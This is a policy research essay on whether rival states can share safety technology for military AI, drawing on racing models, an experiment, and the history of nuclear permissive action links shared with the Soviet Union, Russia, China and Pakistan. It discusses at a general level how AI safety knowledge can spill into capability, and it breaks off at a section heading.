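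In this model, safety research that makes the threshold rise faster favours pausing, while a safety method that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold favours racing. Racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they built the model for companies seeking profit.

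*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a race without restraint. Each country values its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's and gives no weight to accidents, so both cut safety to the lowest workable level. A shared safety method could not make such a country less cautious, but the country would adopt the method only if it did not slow development.

### An experiment with people

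Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested some of this on 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. After five rounds, the race had a one-in-five chance of ending each round.

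Risk compensation predicts more Unsafe choices when the maximum risk is lower. The researchers found no significant difference in Unsafe choices between maximum risks of 90 and 60 per cent. Unsafe choices were more common at 10 per cent, but from the second round on, the difference was not statistically significant once they accounted for the state of the race. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind seemed to matter too, but despite the paper's title, the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest regressions.

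The players risked a private setback, while governments risk a war that would hurt both sides, so the players' behavior is only a rough guide to how governments would act. But it suggests that A's pace may depend more on what A sees B doing than on A's own accident rate. If so, B would gain little by sharing safety methods while visibly rushing its own drones into service.

### How well military AI fits

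In most of these models the race ends when one side wins, but military AI competition rarely has a clear end. A and B will operate many drones for years, and a slightly better recognition model won't decide who controls the sea. This weakens the pressure to win whatever the consequences. Both sides' accidents also count every year, so the number of patrols matters more than who was first.

The models generally assume that states know the risks, but a navy that has run a few hundred trials does not know its accident rate to within a percentage point. If A believes B's help has cut the rate from 4 to 2 per cent, it may double its patrols from 100 to 200 and still expect four accidents. If the true rate is 3 per cent, it should expect six. Overstating how well a safety method works can therefore lead to more accidents, which is a reason to share the test results and their limits along with the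 method.

They also treat each state as one decision-maker that bears the costs of its choices. In A's navy, the officer who orders more patrols may not be the official who answers for a sunk boat. Stafford and colleagues distinguish moral hazard, in which harm is shifted onto others, from risk compensation, but B could face both at once. Militaries also tolerate many accidents when they are in a hurry. Stafford and colleagues cite more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the US military was rapidly modernizing its aircraft.

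The lesson about restraint probably carries over best, because it appears in several models that otherwise differ. If A already flies every drone it has crews and ships for, safer drones will mostly mean fewer accidents. But Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial fix might remove that fear while the weapons were still dangerous.

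B could attach a condition to its help. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of leading are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. In the drone example, B might offer its methods if A flies no more than 150 patrols a year. At a 2 per cent accident rate, that means three expected accidents instead of the original four. B could count the patrols on radar, but it couldn't take the methods back if A broke the limit.

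## How the United States told the Soviet Union about nuclear locks, 1961–1963

The United States told the Soviet Union about the idea of PALs but handed over no drawings or hardware. It attached no conditions, and because it had shared only an idea, it could take nothing back. It is fairly clear that the Americans passed the idea on, but there is much less evidence that the Soviet Union acted on it.

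### A switch in the arming circuit

The United States developed PALs because it was worried about its allies. In 1960, inspectors touring NATO bases found aircraft waiting on runways in Germany and Turkey, carrying live American nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. As the story is usually told, the sentry at the German base said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without orders, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

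A memo by Agnew from early 1961 describes a prototype lock in two parts, joined by a cable. Someone enters the code on the outer part. The inner part, a small decoder deep inside the bomb, holds open a switch in the arming circuits. While the switch is open, the capacitors that fire the detonators can't charge, so the bomb can't explode. The correct code closes the switch. Anyone without the code would have to take the bomb apart to get round the lock.

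In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, describes the equipment available. Longer-range missiles and most bombs would get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that were hard to modify would get an ordinary combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, a part the weapon needed to work. Troops would keep the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon so small that soldiers might carry it close to the front.

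Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal and political requirements for American control, prevent American or allied troops from firing without orders in a crisis or a battle, or make a captured weapon useless. He thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter disobedient troops. The locks could not fully protect a captured weapon, because someone with enough time could bypass them. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when tampered with, a feature engineers developed for later, much more complex PALs.

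Some officials feared that a crash programme would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the equipment was too simple to cause that problem. Kennedy chose the broadest of the five options, which Wiesner expected to cost about $23 million and to take until August 1964.

The same simplicity made the idea easy to pass on. Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, wrote about how an accident could lead to an attack. He said that a child would grasp the PAL once told the concept that a weapon will not work until someone enters a number its guards don't have. A country that could build ballistic missiles could certainly build a switch that responds to a number. Its engineers would also have to fit the switch to their own arming circuits, so drawings of an American bomb would not have helped them much.

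Persuading an army to accept a lock was harder. American commanders resisted PALs for years because they feared losing their independence and thought a faulty lock might disable their weapons in a war. Wiesner's memo proposed a solution in which headquarters could hold the numbers that opened the locks at any level of command. In an emergency, it could release them to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would restore their earlier readiness. A Soviet general would have had the same worries, and learning that his opponents had accepted locks may have been more useful to him than any detail of how they worked.

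### How the idea reached Moscow

In Jeffrey Ding's history of nuclear safety assistance, the disclosures begin with a 1961 article in the Saturday Evening Post, a popular American weekly, which the Pentagon helped prepare. The article could easily reach the Soviet government, since its embassy staff in Washington could buy a copy. But Soviet readers could easily ignore it, because a magazine article is not an official statement and they had reason to suspect propaganda in an American account of how safe American weapons were.

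The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the problem more urgent. The Americans had fitted some PALs by then, but not to the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, which Turkey held although the warheads were American. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. Kennedy had at least as much reason to worry about who could fire the Soviet missiles in Cuba.

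Two months later John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks in a speech at the International Arms Control Symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The symposium had a broad programme, which included a senator's address to the final session, Humphrey's *Regional Arms Control Agreements and the Economics of Disarmament* (1962). McNaughton's speech carried more weight than the magazine article because he was a senior defence official speaking under his own name. It also required no negotiation, and the Soviet government did not have to ask for help, admit that its own controls were weak, or reply.

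The other two contacts, both in 1963, allowed the Soviet side to ask questions. One was a Pugwash conference, part of a series at which scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear weapons in a private capacity. Scientists there could ask how a lock worked without committing their governments to anything, but they had no authority to order one built. The other was a meeting in Chicago with Soviet officials, who were closer to the people with that authority.

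The Americans explained the idea of the lock and the reasons for having one. They also reportedly provided a film on the two-man rule, under which nobody may work on a nuclear weapon alone and each person present must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule complements the lock, because a code gives little protection if one officer can look it up and enter it alone.

The United States kept the designs secret. Kennedy's order was secret and marked as containing restricted data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons. McNaughton could discuss the same programme in public six months later because he described what the lock was for and left out where it sat in the bomb and how to defeat it. The Soviet Union was probably not the main danger if such details got out, because it had thousands of weapons of its own and little use for a stolen American one.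 A terrorist group or a state without nuclear weapons could have gained far more from the details.

The United States was recommending a measure that it had not finished adopting. The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave that priority to locks for weapons in NATO in March 1963, three months after the speech. In August, the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until a feasibility report was ready. A Soviet officer who knew this could have concluded that the Americans were locking the weapons they feared their allies might misuse, but had not yet decided whether to lock missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. Those priorities were reasonable, but they weakened the suggestion that every nuclear power needed locks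 on all its weapons.

### The argument in Washington

American officials disagreed about whether to tell the Soviets. Those in favour argued that an unauthorized Soviet launch would kill Americans, whatever Moscow had intended. They saw almost no downside to revealing the concept, so they thought even a small chance of preventing such a launch justified sharing it.

Opponents feared that Soviet leaders would put their forces on full alert more readily if they had more confidence in their controls. This concern about risk compensation was serious, because locks had a similar effect on American forces. The American military dropped its resistance to PALs partly because they gave it more freedom. With locks, it could spread its weapons across Europe in a period of tension without losing control over their use. Spreading them out made them harder to destroy or capture in a single attack. The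 first weapons on Wiesner's list were Jupiter warheads and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for immediate take-off, and locks made it easier to justify keeping those aircraft on the runway.

How far this applied to the Soviet Union depends on why it kept many of its warheads in storage in the early 1960s, away from the missiles that would carry them. If its leaders did not trust their officers, a lock might have encouraged them to move the warheads onto the missiles. If the cause was technical, as it partly was with missiles that took hours to fuel, a lock would have made little difference. Having more weapons on alert also brings the other side some benefit as well as danger, because a government whose missiles could survive a surprise attack has less reason to launch them at the first warning.

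The other fear was how the American public would react. In 1953 the United States had executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg for conspiring to pass secrets, including atomic ones, to Moscow. Less than ten years later, an administration that volunteered information about its nuclear weapons could expect to be accused of giving secrets away. Making the speech in public helped, because Americans heard it at the same time as the Soviets and nobody could later expose a private deal.

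### Did the Soviet Union build locks because of this?

The claim of success is that the Soviet Union had locks by the end of the 1960s and that it had them because of what the Americans told it.

The evidence for the first part is thin. It includes an article on locks for Soviet missiles by V. F. Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet Union's land-based missile forces from 1972 to 1985. He was in a position to know, but he published the article well after the event, and a Soviet commander had good reason to assure readers that his missiles were under control even if they weren't.

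A lock on a missile may also not be a PAL, since some coded devices block the launch of the missile and not the arming of its warhead. Even specialists mix up the two. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, wrote that for years the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused PALs with "use control systems". A launch lock is still worth having, but it does nothing to protect a warhead that someone has removed from its missile. If Blair was right about the zeros, the episode also shows that a military can install a lock and then choose a code that defeats its purpose. (The Air Force told Congress that it had never used such a code to enable a missile, which does not quite contradict him.)

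Other testimony conflicts with the claim that this sharing worked. The United States approached the Soviet Union about PALs again in 1971, this time offering technology, which may be why NSCAI dated the sharing to the 1970s. By some accounts the Soviets then developed a similar system, but by another they weren't interested and had no PALs of their own. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in his memoir that they relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment to Cuba, implied that they did have technical controls at some point. The 1971 offer suggests that Washington was not confident its earlier hints had worked, although it may only have wanted the Soviets to have a better lock than the one they had.

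The Soviet Union had some form of nuclear lock before it collapsed. Ukraine inherited a large nuclear arsenal in 1991 but could not use it, because the weapons depended on codes and a command system that Moscow controlled. This puts Soviet adoption somewhere in the three decades after McNaughton's speech, though it is hard to date more precisely on present evidence.

The second part of the claim is even harder to support, because the Soviet Union had its own reasons to build locks. Its leaders cared a great deal about political control of the armed forces. During the 1960s they also put many more missiles on alert with warheads attached, and guards at a storage site can't control a warhead on a missile in a silo. Soviet engineers could have thought of a coded switch without American help. The timing fits several explanations. Locks may have made Soviet leaders willing to put more missiles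 on alert, as the opponents in Washington feared, or the decision to put them on alert may have created the need for locks.

How much the American information mattered depends heavily on how likely the Soviet Union was to build locks without it. Suppose, as an invented example, that its chance of building them by 1970 was 60 per cent without the information and 80 per cent with it. If it did build them, the chance that the information made the difference is 20 out of 80, or one in four. If its chance without the information was only 20 per cent, the figure is three in four. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Even if the Soviet Union would have built locks anyway, the information may have brought them forward by a few years, which would have helped because each year without locks carried some risk of an unauthorized launch.

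Soviet documents could settle much of the question of whether the American disclosures influenced Soviet locks. The best evidence of influence would be an order to a weapons laboratory, dated soon after December 1962, that mentioned McNaughton's speech or the American locks. A report by a Soviet participant at Pugwash or Chicago would be nearly as good if it had reached the officials who set requirements for new weapons. Evidence against influence would include a Soviet prototype from 1960, or a design history in which the locks first appear in plans for a new missile silo. Without such evidence, the similarity between Soviet and American locks proves little, because there are few ways to design a switch that requires a code.

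## Why nuclear safety devices reached Russia but not China or Pakistan

Between 1990 and 2007, the United States worked with Russia on the safety of Russian warheads. It helped China and Pakistan guard nuclear material and buildings but gave neither country permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. A Pentagon lawyer could describe the locks of 1962 in a speech, but by the time China and Pakistan wanted similar help, American engineers had moved their safety devices deep inside the weapon, and explaining the devices meant explaining parts of the weapon too.

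### Locks and sensors inside the weapon

A thief could bypass the first PALs by joining the wires on either side of the switch. In later versions, designers put the lock among parts that nobody can reach without damaging the weapon, and made the weapon disable itself after repeated wrong codes. An environmental sensing device also controls the arming circuit but needs no code. It keeps the circuit open until the weapon has gone through the conditions of real use, such as the long acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead in a burning lorry doesn't undergo that acceleration, so it can't arm.

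Suppose state B's engineers want to help state A fit such a sensor to a missile. They need to know how hard the missile accelerates and for how long, because if they set the threshold too low, a fall from a crane might trip the sensor, and if they set it too high, the warhead won't arm in a war. They also need to know where the arming circuit runs and how much space the warhead has to spare. A would have to give these details to a rival. B would reveal something too, because anyone who learns how B's own locks are protected learns where to look for a way around them.

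Drawings wouldn't be enough anyway, because much of the knowledge is tacit. Documents don't capture it, and people pass it on by working together. Engineers who have spent years on such devices know which switches tend to stick after a decade in storage and which odd test results deserve a second look. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China's nuclear weapons laboratory set up its own graduate school partly to keep such knowledge from disappearing between generations. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of the cooperation with both China and Russia, which makes him unusually well informed but also an interested party.

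### China asks for locks

In the early 1980s, Chinese specialists asked Harold Agnew for PALs. Agnew, whose memo had described a prototype American lock twenty years earlier, had left Los Alamos and was visiting Lop Nur, the Chinese test site, as a private citizen. He took the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials turned it down. They said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

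In his history of nuclear safety assistance, Jeffrey Ding counts nine visits to China by American laboratory staff between 1990 and 1999, and reports that China repeatedly requested PALs. China had good reason to want them, since Hecker and his colleagues concluded in a 1994 paper for the Energy Department that it had designed its warheads mainly for reliability and depended on strict handling rules for safety. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design standard under which a weapon produces no significant nuclear yield if its high explosive goes off by accident at any single point. They also seemed to lack insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident.

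The American laboratories wanted to start with basic science, build trust, and move on to warhead safety later, but the State Department confined the programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear material. Officials from six agencies oversaw it, and many worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. The Energy Department then brought in more of its laboratories, China brought in civilian institutes, and the Americans lost the close ties they had formed with Chinese weapons scientists. The programme's main achievement was a week of demonstrations in Beijing in June 1998 on how to guard, control and account for nuclear material.

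In January 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, completed the Cox report, which concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. The committee also alleged that China was using the laboratory programme to gather intelligence, according to *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023). China then broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories.

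A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage the same year. It agreed that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage. It thought the information had probably sped up Chinese work, and that China had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also warned against cutting off scientific contacts, which it thought could be valuable for safety and for command and control. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for most of the period in question, maintains that nobody has ever proved the accusations of espionage there.

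Both sides used the visits to learn about each other. Three of the five Americans who went to Lop Nur in 1990 had ties to US intelligence analysis, and Agnew had carried rock samples from the test tunnels home for Los Alamos to study. When Hecker visited China's weapons laboratory in October 1994, his hosts carried out a nuclear test that week without his knowledge. An official deciding whether to continue the visits would have had to weigh a real intelligence risk against a safety benefit that was still some years away.

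The laboratories tried to restart the programme between 2003 and 2006. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese warhead research and manufacturing, asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, could get his government to agree that it had been legal but not that it had been beneficial. Qian would not drop the condition, partly because the Cox report had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists at home by suggesting that they had stolen their successes.

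### Pakistan gets fences

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials worried that militants, or officers who sympathized with them, might get hold of a weapon or its material. A US package of about $100 million paid for fences, sensors and radiation detectors, but not for permissive action links (PALs).

Some American officials wanted to offer PALs too, while others feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from the locks. Pakistan worried, among other things, that an American lock might contain a kill switch. A fence raises both worries less, because a supplier can deliver one without seeing inside the bunker, and the recipient's own soldiers can put it up and inspect every part.

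A fence slows down an outsider, but only something on the weapon itself can stop an officer with a pass to the bunker. Pakistani officials have since said that their weapons carry code locks of Pakistani design. Outsiders can't check this, and if it is true, Pakistan had to develop the locks without American experience of how they fail.

### Russia moves from containers to warheads

American help to Russia also began with equipment outside the warhead. The Nunn-Lugar programme, named after the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, started in 1991 as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Its aid included secure containers and railway wagons for moving warheads, and equipment for guarding storage sites.

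American and Russian weapons scientists had already worked together. In 1988 they had measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. In April 1993 two senior Russian weapons scientists were guests at the fiftieth anniversary of Los Alamos, and in September the laboratory ran its first joint experiment with a Russian counterpart, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab Timeline*. Such contacts went on for more than a year before there was any agreement on warheads.

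The U.S. and Russian governments signed the *Agreement on the Exchange of Technical Information* (1994) in Moscow on 16 December 1994, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' guide to the documents of the period. In the preamble, each side recognized that an accident with a warhead could have severe consequences, and proposed to make handling safer by sharing experience. The agreement created the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which ran until 2007.

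From 1996 the exchange was part of a wider arrangement of three working groups, which covered warhead safety and security; the monitoring of a nuclear test ban; and computing, experiments and materials. Under the ground rules listed in a history published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), the scientific work kept to unclassified topics and avoided direct applications to warheads. Scientists working on the most sensitive subject therefore had colleagues who met the same foreigners to discuss the behaviour of metals. They could learn whom to trust and which questions would cause trouble before much was at stake.

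Lev Ryabev, a senior Russian nuclear official who helped set up the cooperation, thought reciprocity was essential. "If only one side was benefiting from the cooperation, there would be suspicion," he recalled in a Center for Nonproliferation Studies round table (2023). Kassianova and Hecker (2023), in *The Human Dimension*, give much of the credit to personal relationships between the laboratories. These are the recollections of people who valued the work and may overrate how much their friendships contributed to its success. But the projects did extend beyond physical security. *WSSX*, a photographic record from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, shows work on nuclear weapons safety that the Russian laboratory at Snezhinsk completed with its American counterparts.

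### Passing on knowledge without designs

One way to help another country with a secret device is "negative guidance", which American scientists first used with France. The French described their plans, and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This let the Americans keep their own designs secret and kept the French from working for months on an approach that the Americans already knew would fail.

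Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a design. Each answer roughly halves the remaining possibilities if the question is well chosen, so ten honest answers could pick out one design from 1,024. A careful adviser therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as their subject. The recipient reveals more than the adviser does, since it has to describe its own plans first. The method also works only for a recipient whose engineers can already produce a plausible design, because a country that doesn't know where to begin would learn little from hearing that its ideas are wrong.

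Some American help left the design to the recipient, as with TOBOS, a system Russia built to monitor warheads in their containers. A Russian team could decide what to measure and how to attach the equipment to a Russian container, while the Americans contributed money and experience from similar problems. The two sides could discuss the system fairly openly. Sandia, the American laboratory that specializes in the non-nuclear parts of weapons, recorded conference papers on TOBOS in 2004, and VNIIA, a Russian weapons institute, produced *Russian technologies to provide security and monitoring of NW containers during transportation* (2005).

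Because Russia built the system itself, it had less reason to suspect that the system contained something hidden, and its engineers knew how to repair it. But the United States gave up control, so it could not be sure that Russia would build what the two sides had discussed, or keep it running.

### Does a habit of cooperation explain the difference?

Ding argues that complex safety devices pass between rivals only if the two countries already have a habit of technical cooperation, and his four cases fit this argument. Engineers who know each other can pass on tacit knowledge and have some reason to believe that the other side isn't seeking secrets or attempting sabotage. Simple devices don't require such cooperation, because the recipient can act on the idea alone.

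| Case | Device | Existing technical cooperation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | Simple PAL | Weak | The United States shared the idea |
| China, 1990–1999 | Complex | Weak | It shared basic protection methods but withheld PALs |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | It shared external equipment but withheld PALs |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | It shared work on integrated warhead safety |

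The Atomic Energy Act, the main American law on nuclear secrets, slowed sharing and gave opponents a respectable reason to refuse, but it did not determine which country got help. The Act allows the government to share restricted data with another country only under tight conditions, and it covered Russia as well as China. For Russia, the two governments negotiated a formal agreement, and in March 1996 a presidential directive set policy for the laboratories' work on stockpile safety, but nobody did the same for China.

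The NPT is an even weaker explanation in China's case. It counts any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China did so in 1964. Its ban on helping others make or acquire nuclear weapons covers only help to countries outside that group. It also forbids giving anyone a nuclear weapon or control over one, but a lock is neither. The Energy Department's answer to Agnew therefore looks more like an excuse or excessive caution than a legal necessity. Pakistan is outside the group, so the treaty was a more serious obstacle there, although it is debatable whether a device that stops a weapon from working counts as help in making one.

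Russia's weakness after 1991 is a stronger explanation. The government was short of money and its weapons scientists were going unpaid, so it had reason to accept foreign visitors, and Congress had reason to pay for the visits. Hecker expected to find similar turmoil in China's weapons complex in 1994 but didn't. Chinese security suffered from isolation and lack of expertise, which worried Washington less. The exchange on warheads ended in 2007, when Russia was much richer, which also fits this explanation. But Pakistan was poor and its arsenal worried Washington too, yet American help there stopped at the perimeter of its nuclear sites. Weakness may explain why Russia let foreign visitors in, but not why the work then went further.

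Politics is the greatest problem for Ding's theory, because it may explain the cooperation itself. By 1994 American and Chinese nuclear scientists had been visiting each other for more than fifteen years, and Chinese weapons scientists had shown the Americans sites that no Westerner had seen before. A habit of cooperation was forming, but Washington then restricted the programme to safer topics, and the Cox report ended it. On this reading, China's row of the table shows no such habit because of the same distrust that stopped the United States from sharing PALs.

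The later history of the Russian work also suggests that a habit of cooperation doesn't last without support. In 2013 a narrower arrangement replaced Nunn-Lugar in Russia. It was mostly about sharing safety and accounting expertise with third countries, according to an analyst in The Moscow Times' *US and Russia Sign New Anti-Proliferation Deal* (2013), who had not seen the text. Russia took over full responsibility for protecting its warheads, according to a US government statement carried in Scoop's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and that October the head of the US nuclear security agency said the crisis had dampened work between the laboratories, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

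Russia had ended most of the remaining cooperation by early 2015. Rosatom, its state nuclear company, blamed the US Energy Department for cancelling scientists' visits in 2014, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). The American side's immediate worry was that nobody could now check whether Russia was repairing the fences and cameras. The two countries had worked together for more than twenty years, but the relationship was still too weak to survive a quarrel between their governments.

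A reasonable reading is that governments must first permit sharing, and that a habit of cooperation then determines how much a rival can learn while the permission lasts. The theory is still useful, because two governments that decided to work on the safety of integrated devices could start sooner and go further if their laboratories were already in contact.

Four cases are too few to show why sharing worked with Russia, especially since the United States was the sharing state in all of them. Russia is the only success with complex devices, so any other feature that sets it apart fits the table as well as cooperation does. One such feature is technical parity. The Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and China about 45, so Russian scientists could trade experience with the Americans as peers, while the Chinese would mostly have been learning. Russia also already had nuclear locks.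 TOBOS, the best-known product of the exchange, monitored the weapon's container, and helping with it was much less sensitive than handing over the PALs that China had asked for. The outcomes may therefore differ partly because the countries wanted different things.

China's dealings with Russia might offer a fifth case. The two countries' weapons laboratories began working together in 1992, and the American paper of 1994 suggested, only as an opinion, that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. Very little about the relationship is public. If Russia did help, a fairly new habit of cooperation was enough to make that possible, perhaps with the help of older ties from the 1950s. The case also bears on whether the United States should refuse to share, because a recipient it turns away may get the device elsewhere.

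### What is left of the contact with China

Civilian cooperation recovered best. American laboratories and Chinese civilian institutes held another demonstration of nuclear-material protection in 2005, secured radioactive sources before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and worked together on a Chinese training centre for nuclear security that opened in 2016. It isn't clear how far this work reached the weapons complex. Hecker writes at one point that it greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but his statement elsewhere that nobody is sure, because the direct connection had gone, seems safer.

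Stanford University, where Hecker moved in 2005, also maintained contact with China. From 2014 its researchers held workshops there with weapons-laboratory experts, on nuclear terrorism and later on North Korea. To protect secrets, the participants avoided discussing hardware and worked out what an attacker might do and what a security system would need to achieve. They assumed that China could by then build whatever equipment it wanted. The Covid pandemic halted the workshops in early 2020, according to Brandt and Hecker.

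In July 2026 Hecker described military and technical nuclear cooperation between the two countries as "essentially nonexistent", with only limited unofficial dialogue. He saw little political support in the United States for more cooperation, and compared a recent congressional report on research ties with China to the Cox report. He said the Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories still work together.

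### Where military software resembles an integrated device

At least one safety feature of A's patrol drone, a coded order to return home, is as simple in concept as the first PAL. But the engineers who add it need to know the flight software, because they have to make sure the drone obeys even while it is following a target and decide what it does when the radio link fails. To limit where the drone may go, they also need to know how it works out its position when somebody is jamming its satellite signal.

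Testing the recognition software involves an exchange of information much like the one over a missile's acceleration. B's engineers would need to know which cameras the drone carries, how high it flies and which vessels A expects to meet. Their tests would also reveal some weaknesses of B's own drones. Testing also depends on tacit knowledge, such as an experienced tester's sense of which strange results are flukes and which will recur at sea. In these respects A's software is closer to the later PALs than to the locks of 1962.

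Help with AI testing goes out of date faster than help with warhead safety. A warhead may stay much the same for decades, so a sensor that suits it will continue to do so, but A's navy may retrain its recognition model every few months, and each new version needs fresh tests. B would have to teach A's engineers to do the testing themselves or keep coming back to help, so a lasting working relationship is more valuable than it was for warheads.

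Software also isn't physically protected the way a device inside a warhead is. The receiving state's programmers can remove a check that slows a drone down, or copy a useful piece of the shared code into all their other weapons. But the sharing state can teach a testing method on a civilian model that tells fishing boats from ferries, using pictures of no value to either navy, whereas nuclear engineers had no harmless warhead to practise on.

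## Whether assurance knowledge can be separated from capability knowledge

State B could teach state A to test recognition software using pictures of fishing boats and ferries. This would avoid showing A anything naval, but A's engineers would then apply the lesson to warships, and they might also learn how to build better recognition software. Whether B can teach testing without also teaching development depends partly on whether B is worried about revealing its secrets or about improving A's weapons, because a lesson that reveals none of B's secrets can still make A's drones more dangerous.

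### Testing from the outside

A tester can feed a neural network inputs, record the outputs and count the errors without knowing the data, training methods or engineering that make the network good. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 commercial language models this way in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The models used software tools to do research and serve simulated customers. The researchers ran every task five times to see whether the result changed. They also reworded the instructions, made the tools fail at random and asked the models how confident they were. Anyone can copy this procedure, and it reveals nothing about how OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained the models.

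Wallin and Reddie (2023), in *Time to Act*, argue that assurance knowledge can be separated from capability knowledge because networks with different uses can share a basic structure. Engineers can adapt a test developed for networks that help diagnose patients, for example, to networks that analyse intelligence. Researchers can therefore publish a new evaluation method while withholding the training and engineering that make a particular network perform well. Wallin and Reddie point out that AI companies already publish safety research readily but closely guard their models' structure and training data.

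Companies are an imperfect guide for a navy. They choose what to publish, so their example shows only that some safety research can be published without harming its owner. Companies also don't expect to be attacked with a competitor's products, as a navy might be with a rival's.

Wallin and Reddie concede that safety and capability work often overlap, and that detailed rules for a system's behaviour may be closely tied to its performance. They see more room for cooperation on high-level rules. State A would learn nothing about state B's drones from the rule "Do not attack a vessel until an officer has identified it as hostile". B's engineers might also test the rule "Report a vessel as a threat if it approaches at more than 25 knots", but if B shared it, A's captains would know they could approach at 20 knots without triggering it.

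### How safety work turns into capability

RAND describes three ways that helping a rival with AI safety can make its AI more capable. In the first, the safety technique is dual-use, as with training on human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely, whatever the raters prefer. In RAND's example, the same technique can teach a model to respect freedom and equality or to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology. Officers' ratings could similarly teach a planning assistant to be cautious about recommending strikes, or to recommend them faster. B can't share only a safe version of the technique, because A would supply the ratings that determine what the model learns.

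In the second route, a developer repurposes a test as training material. To find out whether a model can help with cyberattacks, evaluators need a set of break-in tasks and a way to score each attempt. A developer who wants a model to be good at cyberattacks can train it on the same tasks and reward high scores. B has more control over this route because it can explain how it designs and scores such a test without handing over the tasks.

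The third route is spillover. Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings, largely to provide evidence that the model is safe enough for its intended use. According to RAND, findings from this research have in a few cases inspired changes to the basic components of AI systems that made the systems more efficient but no safer. More efficient systems help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese developers under American export controls. B would find it hard to guard against this because nobody knows in advance which findings will have such a use.

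RAND was discussing AI in general. A drone's recognition model learns mainly from labelled pictures, so human feedback matters less. But the second route applies directly, because a set of difficult test pictures can also serve as training data.

### Two further routes in a weapon

Robustness, meaning that a system keeps working in conditions it wasn't trained for, is both a safety property and a military one. Wallin and Reddie define safety work as ensuring correct performance in new conditions, and capability work as getting the most out of a system in pursuit of a goal. That distinction is hard to apply to weapons. If a drone's goal is to find enemy ships, the enemy will deliberately create new conditions with smoke, decoys and fresh paint. Software that copes with them makes the drone less likely to sink a patrol boat by mistake and harder to defeat.

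The other military route is through records of a system's weak points. If B tells A that its drone fails to recognize a ship under certain conditions, it also tells A how to get a ship past the drone. Discussing only civilian models may not prevent this, because Wallin and Reddie note that different AI systems have already proved similar enough for attackers to exploit the same vulnerability in more than one of them. This weakens their case, since attackers can use the same shared structure that lets engineers reuse a test. If B shows A a paint pattern that fools a ferry detector, A's engineers will probably try it against B's drones.

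### Sorting one assurance file

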